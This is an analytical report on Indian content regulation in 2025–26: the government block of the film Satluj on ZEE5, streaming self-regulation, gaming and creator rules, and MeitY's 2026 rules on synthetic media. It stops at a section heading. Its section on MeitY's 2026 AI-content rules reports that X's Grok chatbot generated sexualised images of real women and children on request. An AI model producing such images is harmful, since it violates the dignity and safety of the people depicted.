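On 11 July the Committee found that the block was justified under Section 69A and should stay in place. According to The Pioneer's *Film Satluj faces continued OTT ban over sovereignty concerns* (2026), ministry sources said the Committee considered the film a threat to India's sovereignty and integrity.

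None of these accounts mentions a viewer's complaint to ZEE5 or an appeal to its industry council. The whole case took place at Level III, and the Committee reached its decision six days after the removal.

### Who ordered the removal?

The reports disagree about who ordered the removal. PTI's sources said that officials had directed ZEE5 to take the film down on 5 July and would send the matter to the Committee afterwards. The Tribune's *Against national security* reported that the Committee itself ordered an interim block on 5 July, but the newspaper's own photo caption said the ministry had asked for the removal.

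PTI's version is more likely. The government would have had no reason to announce on 7 July that it planned to refer the film to a committee that had already banned it. PTI's version also fits Rule 16, under which the ministry's Secretary can order an emergency block before the Committee reviews it. The Tribune's version would be harder for the government to defend, because the Committee can only recommend a block.

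The ministry has not published the order, and Tripathi could not find the text. According to Tripathi, Hindustan Times and The Indian Express reported that the order cited Section 69A together with Part III of the Rules. Everything known about the reasons for the order comes from unnamed officials.

### Can Section 69A reach a streaming service?

ZEE5 is not a government agency, so Section 69A applies to it only if it is an intermediary. The IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of another person. Tripathi argues that this describes ZEE5 when it hosts a viewer's comment, but not when it buys a film and sells subscriptions to watch it. If that is right, the order rested only on Rules 15 and 16, which cannot go further than the Act.

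A commenter on the article replied that the Act's definition of an intermediary is inclusive, so the objection is irrelevant. Government lawyers would probably make a similar argument. The definition lists examples such as search engines and online marketplaces, but those companies mostly handle other people's material. Tripathi has the better argument on the wording of the Act. No court appears to have decided the point.

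Officials used confused language about ZEE5's legal status. One said that ZEE5 had to follow its obligations under the "intermediary guidelines", and a senior government functionary later called the service an intermediary, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Mulls Changes in IT Rules for OTT Platforms, Action Against ZEE5* (2026). That label would bring ZEE5 within Section 69A, but it would weaken the other complaint against the company. The Tribune reported that the Committee asked ZEE5 and the producers why nobody had done due diligence before streaming a film that the CBFC had objected to. That question makes much more sense for a company that chooses its films than for one that only carries them.

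The government could instead have sent an order to internet providers, which are certainly intermediaries. But a provider generally cannot block a single film inside an encrypted streaming app. It would have had to block all of ZEE5, and the Rules allow orders only against specific items. The government therefore needs the service's cooperation to remove one film without blocking the rest.

ZEE5 had reasons to cooperate even if the order was invalid. Its parent company, Zee Entertainment, runs television channels that need permission from the same ministry. If ZEE5 was unsure whether officials regarded it as an intermediary, it may also not have wanted to risk the prison term for intermediaries that disobey.

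### Did the government follow the emergency procedure?

The Committee held no hearing before the removal, so Rule 16 is the only rule in Part III that could have authorised it. PTI's report described that rule but did not confirm that the ministry had used it.

ZEE5 received the order some time on Sunday, so the 48-hour deadline for referring the case to the Committee expired on Tuesday. That day, government sources still said the film would be referred. The ministry may have met or missed the deadline by a few hours, and nobody can check which without the order and the Committee's records.

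The Rules also require written reasons for an emergency block. Tripathi considers the possibility that an official telephoned the company and issued no written order. The News Minute's account of a formal communication makes this less likely, though that communication could still have lacked the required reasons.

Whether the film was an emergency is also debatable. The government can argue that it was already online, that people were copying it, and that an order after weeks of hearings would have come too late. However, the CBFC had known the film's contents since 2022, and the events it shows happened more than thirty years ago. MIB gave the 25 erotic services ten months' warning before blocking them.

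Accounts differ on whether the makers had a hearing afterwards. The Tribune reported that the Committee "engaged" the producers and ZEE5 before its decision. According to Tripathi, Trehan said that every communication about the film had reached him through lawyers and intermediaries. Both accounts could be true if officials dealt with the companies but not the director.

Tripathi points out that the Code of Ethics duties ZEE5 allegedly breached had been stayed since 2021. But the Bombay judges left Rule 16 in force, and that rule rests on the grounds in Section 69A, not on the Code. The stay therefore does not settle whether the removal was lawful. The ministry has since formed the Committee, so publishers could now go back to court over Rule 14.

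### The security case and the replies to it

According to The Tribune, officials feared that "anti-national forces" could misuse parts of the film. The CBFC had raised the same concern when it considered the cinema version. Punjab's insurgency remains a sensitive subject in the state, which votes for a new assembly early in 2027. The government may also hold intelligence that it cannot publish. A court would normally give weight to the government's assessment of the risk, since judges are poorly placed to predict unrest.

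But the reason ministry sources gave was the film's point of view. The Pioneer reported that the Committee found the narrative "not balanced" because it "whitewashes the acts of the militants" while highlighting the excesses of the security forces. Bittu similarly said that a film should present Punjab's history in its entirety. Neither Section 69A nor the Constitution's list of permitted restrictions includes a lack of balance. To justify the block, the government would have to show that the film's one-sidedness made disorder or a threat to the country's integrity likely. The officials quoted in the press did not point to any disorder the film had caused.

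The central events are not in serious dispute, because the courts convicted Khalra's killers. The makers say they based the film on court records, witness testimony, published documents and official replies to freedom-of-information requests. A film can still mislead with true facts, but most political films leave something out.

The officials also objected to how the film was released. One told PTI that the makers "kept sitting on the suggested cuts" and quietly released it under a new title instead of following "the laid down norms". The same official accepted that the CBFC has no jurisdiction over streaming. Film journalists made this point in a letter to the information minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. According to The Wire, they noted that his ministry had told the Lok Sabha the same thing on 17 December 2025. The journalists called the removal executive overreach.

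The makers are right on this point. They used a lawful route that the government had described to Parliament less than seven months earlier. The officials' irritation is understandable, because the route made four years of argument over cuts pointless, but that is a reason to change the law rather than block the film.

Full copies of the film were circulating on torrent sites, Google Drive and WhatsApp within hours of the block, according to Tripathi. Dosanjh encouraged fans to share them, while ZEE5 appealed twice against piracy. Sikh organisations and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a Punjab political party, announced public screenings. These would be unlawful because public screenings, unlike streaming, require a CBFC certificate.

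### The petition in the High Court

On 9 July, Sharwan Singh, a law student and ZEE5 subscriber, asked the Punjab and Haryana High Court to restore the film. He argued that removing it without a disclosed order violated the public's right to receive information and deprived subscribers of something they had paid for. He also asked whether officials could "compel, induce or otherwise secure" the withdrawal of a lawful film without a reasoned order, according to The Tribune's *Punjab & Haryana HC dismisses petition seeking restoration of Diljit-starrer 'Satluj'*.

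On 17 July Acting Chief Justice Ashwani Kumar Mishra and Justice Rohit Kapoor declined to take up the petition, which they thought was proxy litigation for the producers. "Let the aggrieved person come forward," they said, according to Bar and Bench. Singh's lawyer withdrew the petition and said the director might file one. The judges added that they were "not averse to judicial review" of the government's action.

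The ruling therefore leaves open whether the block is legal. The judges' caution is defensible, since the producers or ZEE5 could give a court far better evidence than a subscriber. But by early December 2026 neither the makers nor ZEE5 appeared to have filed a challenge.

The secrecy of the order does not prevent a legal challenge. When the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in 2015, it relied on the requirement to record reasons in writing so that people can contest them. Tripathi recalls that when the government blocked the website of the satirist Tanul Thakur, the Delhi High Court made it hand over a copy of the order. Trehan or the producers could ask a court for the same, but they would have to start a case without knowing the reasons they were contesting. ZEE5 did receive the government's communication, but it has the most to lose from a dispute with the ministry.

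### The plan for compulsory certificates

In mid-July government sources told several news organisations that the ministry was considering requiring CBFC certificates for films on streaming services and taking action against ZEE5. The reports differed on what would need a certificate. CINA Radio's *Amid Satluj row, Centre may make CBFC certification mandatory* (2026) mentioned films that premiere online, while NDTV's sources spoke of films "and similar content", which could include series.

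As of early December 2026, there appears to be no draft amendment to carry out the plan and no announced action against ZEE5.

There is a reasonable argument for putting cinemas and streaming services under one system, which would treat them equally. A film needs a certificate to be shown in a cinema with two hundred seats but not on a service with millions of subscribers, and a producer who dislikes the CBFC's decision can release the film online instead.

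The history of *Satluj* is also the best argument against compulsory certification, under which the uncut film would have had no lawful release in India. The CBFC's demands grew from 21 cuts to 127 over several years. The Wire noted that in 2021 the government abolished the tribunal that heard appeals against the CBFC, so a dissatisfied producer now has to go to a High Court. The ministry's September 2026 guidelines for the CBFC also mention "anti-national" content and restrict material that could affect foreign relations, according to Hindustan Times' *CBFC’s new film rules mention ‘anti-national’ content, internet reacts* (2026). Compulsory certification would presumably bring streaming films under those standards.

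If the ministry made approval before release compulsory by amending the IT Rules, as the sources suggested, the legal basis would be weak. The Bombay judges doubted that the IT Act allows even a code of ethics for publishers, and compulsory approval is a much heavier restriction. An Act of Parliament would avoid that problem but could still be challenged on free-speech grounds.

### Advice, warnings and unreleased films

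The ministry had already tried to stop another ZEE5 title that year, and on that occasion the company fought back.

In October 2025 MIB sent streaming services and their councils an advisory about films, series and documentaries, particularly those on gangsters and criminals. It repeated the Code's call for caution over sovereignty, security, foreign relations and public order. Storyboard18's *MIB warns OTT platforms* (2025) described the advisory as a warning against content that hurts India's image. The advisory did not list India's image among its concerns, but a cautious company could easily read it the same way.

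Six months later the ministry cited that general advisory in a letter about one documentary. ZEE5 planned to release *Lawrence of Punjab*, named after the jailed gangster Lawrence Bishnoi, on 27 April 2026. Punjab Police told the ministry that it could glorify organised crime and cause unrest. On 24 April the ministry wrote that ZEE5 "is advised not to release the said content", according to Lokmat Times' *Centre advises ZEE5 against releasing gangster-based documentary amid law and order concerns* (2026).

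The letter had the effect of a ban. The Punjab and Haryana High Court closed a petition against the documentary the same day because the government had already advised ZEE5 against releasing it, according to LiveLaw's *Punjab & Haryana High Court Closes Plea Against 'Lawrence Of Punjab'* (2026). The Delhi High Court disposed of a petition by Bishnoi for the same reason, and ZEE5 did not release the documentary on the planned date.

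Zee challenged the April letter in court, arguing that it had in effect stopped the release without legal authority or due process. Justice Jagmohan Bansal of the Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed the letter on 11 May, according to *Punjab and Haryana HC Lifts Ban on ZEE5 Documentary on Lawrence Bishnoi* (Ojha, 2026). After watching the documentary, he found that it compiled public material about several gangs, did not glorify them, and conveyed that gangsters live short lives that cause suffering.

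Justice Bansal found that the ministry had repeated the wording of Section 69A without recording its own conclusion that a block was necessary, and had not named any clause of the Code that the documentary broke. Since the material was already public, releasing it could not threaten public order, because such a threat requires a disturbance that affects the community at large.

Zee's lawyer agreed to drop the words "Lawrence", "Bishnoi" and "Punjab" from the title, trailer and poster, and the judge allowed the release on that condition.

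This ruling would help the makers of *Satluj* if they sued. The same High Court issued it two months before the film's removal, and it requires the ministry to reach its own reasoned conclusion and judge a work as a whole. They could still lose, because the government relied on sovereignty and security in July as well as public order, and because a Committee has since examined the film. The court would need to see the order to know whether the ministry had corrected its earlier mistake.

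Other titles have changed or stayed unreleased without any ruling that a court could review. Amazon re-edited *Tandav* in early 2021, before the Rules took effect, after the complaints that also put its executive at risk of arrest. Tripathi calls those edits forced. Netflix holds the rights to Dibakar Banerjee's film *Tees* but has not released it. No government order against *Tees* has come to light. Netflix may have judged the film a poor investment or feared the reaction, and outsiders cannot tell which.

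Copyright makes such decisions more powerful, because a service usually buys exclusive rights and nobody else can lawfully show a title it drops. Tripathi suggests that the Copyright Act might help, since it provides for compulsory licences when an owner unreasonably refuses to let the public see a work. A producer could also ask for a contract that returns the rights if the service withdraws the film or fails to release it within a set time. These remedies might help a film like *Tees*, where the only known obstacle is the company that owns it, but they would not have helped *Satluj* while the government's order stood.

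## Attempts to extend the model to gaming, creators and ordinary users

Between 2023 and 2026 the government tried to extend the streaming model to online games played for money, videos by independent creators, and news posted by ordinary users, borrowing different parts of it for each.

| Plan | Level I: the company | Level II: an industry body | Level III: the government | Position in early December 2026 |
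|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming rules, April 2023 | A complaints officer at the gaming company | Would approve each money game before release | No committee, but MeitY could withdraw a body's designation | Overtaken by a ban on money games in August 2025 |
| MIB's proposed code, November 2025 | Not settled for creators | Not settled for creators | Not settled for creators | Apparently not issued |
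| Draft amendment, March 2026 | Left out for users' posts | Left out for users' posts | Committee hearings and MIB blocking orders | Apparently not in force for users' posts |

### Industry bodies for online games

The April 2023 amendment to the IT Rules, which also provided for the fact-check unit, set up a system for approving games in which players deposit money hoping to win more. MeitY would designate industry bodies, and a gaming company would have to join one and submit each game to it. The body could approve a game only if it involved no wagering on an outcome and the company kept out minors and followed the body's rules on protecting players. Those rules had to address addiction, financial loss and fraud, and let players limit the time and money they spent.

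The DPCGC hears complaints about titles that are already available, whereas a gaming body would have decided which games could launch. That is closer to the CBFC's job, except that an industry association would have done it.

The conditions for becoming such a body were hard to combine. Its members had to represent the gaming industry, while its directors had to be free of conflicts of interest and include people from fields such as child rights and psychology. Several industry groups applied, but MeitY considered them too closely tied to the companies they would supervise and designated none. By early 2024 the ministry was thinking of certifying games itself. The new duties on gaming companies were due to start three months after MeitY designated three bodies, so they never started.

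Industry control was a more serious worry in gaming than in streaming. A streaming service that loses a case before the DPCGC may have to change a rating, but a company whose game was rejected would have lost the product. Indian courts have long distinguished games of skill from gambling, and companies offering rummy and fantasy cricket relied on that distinction. The rules did not define "wagering", so associations of those companies would also have had to decide whether paid games of skill counted, and therefore whether much of the industry was legal.

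As safeguards, the rules required each body to have outside directors and let MeitY suspend or revoke its designation. The ministry could have tested these safeguards by designating one body for a limited period. A petition in the Delhi High Court raised a more basic objection, that the Constitution leaves gambling to the states and that the central government had handed a regulator's job to private bodies.

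Parliament made the plan pointless in August 2025, when it passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act within two days of its introduction. The Act bans online money games, whether they depend on skill or chance, along with advertising them or processing payments for them. Anyone who offers one faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million rupees. The government cited addiction, debt and suicides, and estimated that players were losing about 200 billion rupees a year. E-sports and games without stakes remain legal, and the Act assigns the classification of games to a public authority. Gaming companies challenged the ban in several High Courts, and the Supreme Court took over those cases in September 2025.

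No industry body ever approved or refused a game, so the episode is little evidence of how well one would have judged. But it shows the danger of delaying every other duty until such a body exists. Streaming services, by contrast, had to rate their titles and answer complaints from the start, whether or not they had a council.

### *India's Got Latent* and the judges' doubts

In early 2025 the podcaster Ranveer Allahbadia made a joke about incest as a guest on *India's Got Latent*, a YouTube comedy show hosted by Samay Raina. Police in more than one state opened cases against him, and he asked the Supreme Court to combine them. The judges gave him interim protection, and on 3 March they asked the government to consider guidelines for online content. The court also took up a petition from the Cure SMA Foundation, a charity for people with spinal muscular atrophy, which objected to Raina's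 jokes about disabled people.

Storyboard18's *SC asks centre to consult NBSA in framing social media content guidelines* (2025) reports that on 25 August 2025 the Court gave the government until November to file draft guidelines, in consultation with the News Broadcasting Standards Authority. The Authority, a self-regulatory body that news channels set up, was an odd choice of adviser for a case about comedians. The judges wanted guidelines "broad and wide enough to cater to future needs", according to the order quoted in Storyboard18's *Call for inclusive public consultation on draft guidelines for social media influencers*.

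When the case returned on 27 November, Chief Justice Surya Kant was surprised that a person could start a channel and answer to nobody, according to LiveLaw's *Self-Regulation For Online Media Ineffective* (2025). That overstated the gap, since Allahbadia was in court because the police had opened criminal cases. But Part III does not fit a creator well. Its definition of a streaming publisher covers a company that both helps determine the content and provides the computer system people use to watch it. Raina chose what went into the show, and YouTube provided the system. The definition also covers "functionally similar" entities, which leaves some room to argue that a professional creator is a publisher.

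Amit Sibal, appearing for the broadcasters' association, told the judges that streaming services were following the Code voluntarily despite the Bombay stay. He argued that only user-generated content lacked regulation, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Comics directed to host awareness programme on medical treatment*. The association also had a complaints body under the retired judge Gita Mittal that had handled thousands of cases. That figure probably includes television, because Mittal has chaired the association's council for television programmes and its streaming council had a different chair when MIB registered it.

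The Chief Justice told Sibal that "self styled bodies will not help" and asked why violations kept happening if self-regulation worked. But the incident before the Court had happened on YouTube, where neither streaming council had any power, so it was poor evidence against them. The Chief Justice also argued that a regulator should be free from the influence of those who profit from the content. This argument is stronger, given that lawyers for Amazon and Netflix sat on the DPCGC's first board. The Chief Justice wanted a neutral and autonomous body instead, but the Inter-Departmental Committee would not meet that description either, since its members are officials.

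Justice Joymalya Bagchi observed that offensive material can reach millions of viewers before the authorities react, and asked whether platforms should have a duty to identify it themselves. A more independent council would not solve this problem. A streaming service has fifteen days to decide a complaint, which is tolerable for a series that people will watch for years, but a short clip may have reached most of its viewers by then. Checking every upload first would be fast enough, but it would mean screening speech before publication.

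The judges seemed aware of that danger. They changed "preventive mechanism" in their order to "effective mechanism" after Sibal objected that "preventive" suggested pre-censorship. The Chief Justice said the Court would not approve anything that could "gag somebody". On age limits, he recommended warnings and parental controls, but doubted that warnings were enough without age verification.

### The ministry's proposed code

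A week before that hearing, on 20 November 2025, MIB had given the Court a note proposing a new code of ethics. The ministry accepted in it that Part III had to be "redrafted" to fit the constitutional protection of speech, according to Storyboard18. The code would have four parts:

- standards for all digital content, including news, streaming and user posts
- rules for streaming services
- rules for user posts on platforms such as YouTube and Instagram, which MIB was still considering
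- rules for online news, which MIB had not yet worked out.

The case had begun with a YouTube show, but the section on YouTube was the one MIB had left open. The detailed proposals mostly concerned streaming services, which already had a code.

MIB's proposal would keep the existing age ratings, classification criteria, parental locks and age checks for streaming, according to ThePrint's *Post 'India's Got Latent' row, Centre proposes big changes to IT Rules*. Major services would have 24 months to provide at least one accessibility feature across their whole catalogue for viewers with impaired sight or hearing. The proposal would remove the section of general principles, which tells services to be cautious about matters such as sovereignty and public order.

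The standards for all content would have replaced that section with much stricter rules, taken largely from the Programme Code for television. They would have barred content that offended "good taste or decency", contained "half truths", or represented vulgar or suggestive themes. One item on ThePrint's list would bar content unsuitable for unrestricted public exhibition. In Indian film law that phrase describes a U certificate, so the item, read literally, would forbid every A-rated series that the second part of the same code allows. MIB may have intended exceptions, but as written the proposal undermined the age ratings, which exist to let adults watch content unsuitable for children.

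Article 19(2) lists the only grounds on which the state may restrict speech, and taste and half-truths are also missing from that list. The Bombay judges had already objected to making the Programme Code binding on online publishers, so MIB's plan to meet the constitutional objection repeated part of what had caused it. Storyboard18 reported that the standards would also prohibit the promotion of "anti-national attitudes". At the November hearing Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for a disability rights activist, warned that officials could use such a vague term against critics of the government. Justice Bagchi asked in reply what should happen to a video claiming that part of the country did not belong to India.

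The definition of obscenity had a firmer basis. MIB borrowed it from Section 67 of the IT Act and the former penal code, and proposed the community standards test that the Supreme Court set out in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal*. Under that test, a court considers how the material would strike an average person by the standards of the day. A rule on obscenity helps enforce an offence that Parliament created, so it would be easier to defend under Section 87 than the 2021 Code.

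MIB referred to demands from civil society on AI-generated content and deepfakes, but planned to copy a section from draft rules that MeitY had published on 22 October 2025. MeitY had written that draft for intermediaries, while MIB's code was for publishers. A platform needs a way to find out whether a stranger's video is synthetic, whereas a streaming service can ask the producer. This leaves professional creators in an awkward position, because it is often unclear which of the two they resemble. MIB does not seem to have proposed a separate age rating for AI-generated titles, so an AI-made series would presumably be rated like any other.

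The judges suggested that the government publish its draft for comment and then set up a committee of experts and people with judicial experience. They were due to return to the matter in four weeks. As of early December 2026, MIB does not appear to have issued the code. MeitY's February 2026 amendment dealt with AI-generated content on platforms, while MIB advised publishers. In November 2026 it asked streaming services and news sites to take more care in nine areas, including AI-generated content and the time-stamping of visuals, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

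### News posted by ordinary users

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published the draft Second Amendment Rules, which would make two changes to Part III. The first would apply Rules 14 to 16, which cover the Inter-Departmental Committee and the blocking procedures, to news and current affairs content posted by "users who are not publishers". Platforms, currently subject only to the blocking rules, would also come before the Committee. The second would let the Committee hear any matter MIB refers to it, without requiring a complaint.

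The draft brings in users' posts only for the purposes of Rules 14, 15 and 16, while the duty to follow the Code of Ethics and the three-tier complaints system come from Rule 9. Several critics nonetheless read the draft as giving users all the duties of a publisher. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that users would have to follow the Code and set up a multi-level system of self-regulation, and Thyagarajan, in *Centre proposes to scrutinise online news content even without complaint*, wrote that the three-tier mechanism would reach them.

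The narrower reading leaves users with less protection than publishers in one respect. A streaming service can answer a complaint itself and then defend its decision before a council chaired by a retired judge. A user would have neither opportunity, and officials would be the first to examine the post.

The draft also gives no standard for judging users. The Committee currently decides whether a publisher has broken the Code, but if the Code does not bind users, it is unclear what a user would have to do wrong to deserve a warning or an order to apologise. Deletion and blocking would still need grounds such as public order or national security.

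The Bombay High Court suspended Rule 9's two main provisions, but Rules 14 to 16 remain in operation. Intentionally or not, the proposal extends only the part of the system that the stay left in force. According to The Wire (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the Committee would gain power over users before any court had settled whether the Code of Ethics framework was constitutional. SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* (2026) makes a similar point, calling the wider remit a way around the pending cases.

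Much would depend on what counts as news. The Rules define it as new or noteworthy content, especially about recent events of a "socio-political, economic or cultural nature". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, gave an example in ThePrint's *MeitY secretary says every social media user posting on current affairs* (2026). A post about having enjoyed an AI summit would not be news, but an account of the same event written to inform a wider audience might be. Krishnan accepted that this was a grey area. Jayshree Bajoria of Human Rights Watch worried about people who post a photo of a broken streetlight or share a joke. Many such posts would count as news under Krishnan's distinction if they were meant to tell others about a problem.

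### A clarification or a new power?

MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments to Information Technology* (2026), the notice that accompanied the draft, called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural in nature". Krishnan said that MIB considered all news its responsibility and had asked for jurisdiction over users' posts. The government could already block those posts under Sections 69A and 79, so the change would only move some of the work between ministries. The Week's *Meity meets platforms advocacy groups on draft IT rules tweaks* (2026) quoted him as asking, "To a person outside government, why should it make a difference".

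Past practice partly supports this account. MIB had already used Rule 16 against users' links to the BBC documentary in 2023, and existing rules let it send some matters to the Committee on its own initiative.

The rest of the draft is hard to call a clarification, since Rule 14 allows penalties that have never applied to ordinary users, such as a reprimand or an order to apologise. Removing the reference to complaints would also cut the last formal link between the Committee and anyone outside government who objects to a post. Amnesty International argued in its *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) that officials would then both choose and decide the cases, with no independent review. Amnesty was also concerned that the Committee would rule on what is fake or misleading, but the draft adds no such ground.

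Krishnan also admitted a practical difficulty and promised to examine it. The Committee might hear a platform while the person who wrote the post is absent, and the platform cannot rewrite someone else's words or apologise on their behalf. Giving users notice and a chance to reply would solve part of the problem, but many users are anonymous or live abroad, and others could not easily defend a post before a committee in Delhi.

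The timing added to the suspicion. Human Rights Watch reported that X had told scores of users since February that it had blocked their posts in India. Many of the posts were satire or came from opposition politicians. Krishnan denied that satire was a target, but the denial is hard to check because government blocking orders are usually secret.

### Binding advisories and the draft's progress

The draft would also make a change to Part II that is unrelated to the three levels. Platforms would have to comply with MeitY's written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice to keep their safe harbour. Each document would have to state its legal basis and whom it covers, and be consistent with the IT Act. The change covers only duties under Part II, so it would not make MIB's advisories to streaming services binding.

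Krishnan said that platforms had asked which advisories they had to follow. MeitY planned to collect the existing ones in a single document and drop any that were inconsistent. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) saw a move towards continuous supervision, in which the ministry could respond quickly to a fraud campaign or an outbreak of deepfakes. The faster process allows less scrutiny. The government must lay rules before Parliament, as SFLC.in pointed out, but an advisory can take effect without that step, and the draft does not require MeitY to publish it. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance, feared in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that platforms would treat an official's preference like a lawful order.

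MeitY twice extended the consultation, which closed on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India* (2026). The industry had asked for more time, consultation before each advisory, and a clear distinction between the roles of platforms, publishers and users. Some groups wanted the ministry to withdraw the draft. Krishnan said MeitY had an open mind and cited online gaming as a field where comments had changed the rules. Comments may have changed the 2023 amendment, but the ban on money games followed two years later.

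In August an official said MeitY might bring in the rule on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). This suggests the changes on users' posts had become harder to finish, and they do not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026.

Officials have since discussed making platforms more responsible for users' content instead. Business Standard reported in November that the government was considering limiting full safe harbour protection to services that pass messages between users without interfering. Officials also want people to be able to ask a platform directly to remove a deepfake or non-consensual image of themselves. This would resemble Level I, where complaints go to the company first, except that the complainant would be the person in the picture.

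## India's 2026 rules for AI-generated content

On 2 January 2026 MeitY wrote to X about Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot. Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and the resulting images appeared on X. The letter went to X's chief compliance officer in India, according to News On AIR (2026), the government broadcaster's news service. The letter also objected to fake accounts set up to share obscene images of women.

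According to Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026), MeitY ordered X to carry out a "technical, procedural and governance-level" review of Grok and to act against accounts that had used it to make sexually explicit images of women and children. Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy* adds that the review had to cover how Grok processes prompts and generates images. MeitY gave X 72 hours to report what it had done.

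### Who answered for Grok's images

The letter threatened legal consequences for X, its "responsible officers" and the users who had broken the law, according to MyInd's *Government warns X over failure to curb obscene AI-generated content*. X stood to lose its safe harbour. The ministry also cited the IT Act's offences on obscenity and privacy, the penal code, and the laws on the indecent representation of women and sexual offences against children. A platform that knows of certain crimes and does not report them can also be prosecuted under laws other than the IT Act, as The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content* noted.

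X replied by 8 January, but MeitY was reportedly dissatisfied and asked for more, according to Mondaq's *Concerns Mount Around AI Guardrails as Grok Goes on an Undressing Spree* (2026). Government sources told Storyboard18 that by 11 January X had taken down the content the ministry had flagged, deleted 600 accounts and promised stronger safeguards (*After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*, 2026). The press reported penalties only for users, and nobody appears to have charged X or its officers.

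It is debatable whether X was an intermediary for these images. A company that selects or modifies content has more trouble qualifying for safe harbour, and X's own software modifies the photograph when Grok turns it into a sexual image. X argued that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content should face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. That argument has some force, since Grok makes such images only when a user asks, but X, not the user, decides which requests Grok refuses. No Indian court appears to have settled the question. MeitY did not need an answer, because the threat to X's safe harbour seems to have been enough to get the images removed.

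### What counts as synthetic

MeitY notified new rules for AI-generated content on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. It had published a draft in October 2025, so work on the rules began before the Grok episode.

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) define synthetically generated information as audio, images or video that someone has made or altered by computer so that it appears authentic. The content must also depict a person or event that viewers are likely to take for real. The definition covers a cloned voice or a realistic video of a riot that never happened, but not an obvious cartoon, even one made entirely with AI.

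Plain text falls outside the definition. The gazette lists only audio and visual content, and MeitY confirmed this in its FAQs, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026). A news article fabricated by a chatbot therefore needs no label, although platforms' older duties still apply to unlawful text, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026).

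The definition also excludes:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, unless it produces a false document or record
- work done solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, without generating or altering any material part of the original.

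MeitY's answers, reproduced in its *IT Act & Rules* (2026), give blurring a number plate and adding subtitles as examples of unregulated edits. The same document lists translation as exempt and voice cloning as synthetic, which leaves the status of AI dubbing unclear, because a tool that makes an actor speak Tamil in a copy of the actor's own voice does both. Satire is also uncertain. Nishith Desai Associates expect clear parodies to fall outside the definition, but think people will disagree about re-enactments and embellished footage.

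### What platforms must stop and what they must label

An intermediary whose service lets people make or share synthetic content must use "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to stop users from making or spreading unlawful material. The gazette names four categories:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and obscene, vulgar, indecent or sexually explicit content
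- false documents and electronic records
- content about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive.

The October draft applied only to services that create or alter synthetic content. Nishith Desai Associates think the final wording could also cover messaging apps and cloud storage.

The words "vulgar" and "indecent" may hold AI content on platforms to a stricter standard than streaming services, which can show sexual nudity to adults under an A rating. The rule's wording is ambiguous. It could cover only vulgar content that already breaks some other law, or it could add vulgarity to the list of things platforms must stop. On the wider reading, the rule would be open to one of the objections that brought down the fact-check amendment, that it was too vague.

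Synthetic content outside the four categories is allowed with a label. The label must be prominent, and an audio recording must begin with a disclosure. The October draft had required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, or the disclosure to run during the first 10% of a recording, but the final rules in the gazette set no percentage. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, told Outlook India in *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* (2026) that a fixed share may have been impractical, particularly for audio, but that platforms would now interpret "prominent" differently.

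Where technically feasible, the file must also carry permanent metadata or a similar marker, with a unique identifier showing which company's system made or changed it. The company may not offer a way to remove the label or the marker. MeitY's examples are a "remove watermark" button and an option to export without metadata. This ban covers little beyond the company's own product, and Waghre pointed out that tools for removing watermarks from AI videos had appeared almost immediately.

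Before a post appears, social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the post if either the answer or the check shows that it is.

Under the gazetted rules, a large platform is responsible for taking "reasonable and proportionate" measures to check users' declarations about synthetic content. The same sentence also makes it responsible for ensuring that nothing synthetic goes up without a declaration or label, which no detection tool can guarantee. A platform that knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on content that breaks the rules is deemed to have neglected its duties of care, and so risks losing its safe harbour. Nishith Desai Associates note that the amendment does not define how much a platform must know. They expect cautious companies to label so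 much that users stop noticing the labels.

The amendment also lets an intermediary take down a post to comply with the Rules, even with automated tools, without risking its safe harbour. There is no corresponding penalty for removing a lawful post.

### From 36 hours to three

The amendment shortened nearly every deadline in Part II.

| What the intermediary must do | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
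|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a complaint by the person shown, about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve certain other requests to remove content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
| Remind users of the rules and penalties | Once a year | Every 3 months |

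The three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, whether or not AI was used to make it. A newspaper cartoon and a deepfake are therefore subject to the same deadline once an official sends a notice. In MeitY's example, a platform that receives a notice about a deceptive synthetic video at 11 am must disable the video by 2 pm.

An officer still needs written authorisation to send a notice, and a police officer must still hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. The government added safeguards to the notice procedure in November 2025. Digital India, its technology programme, said they made removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable".

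### The argument over speed

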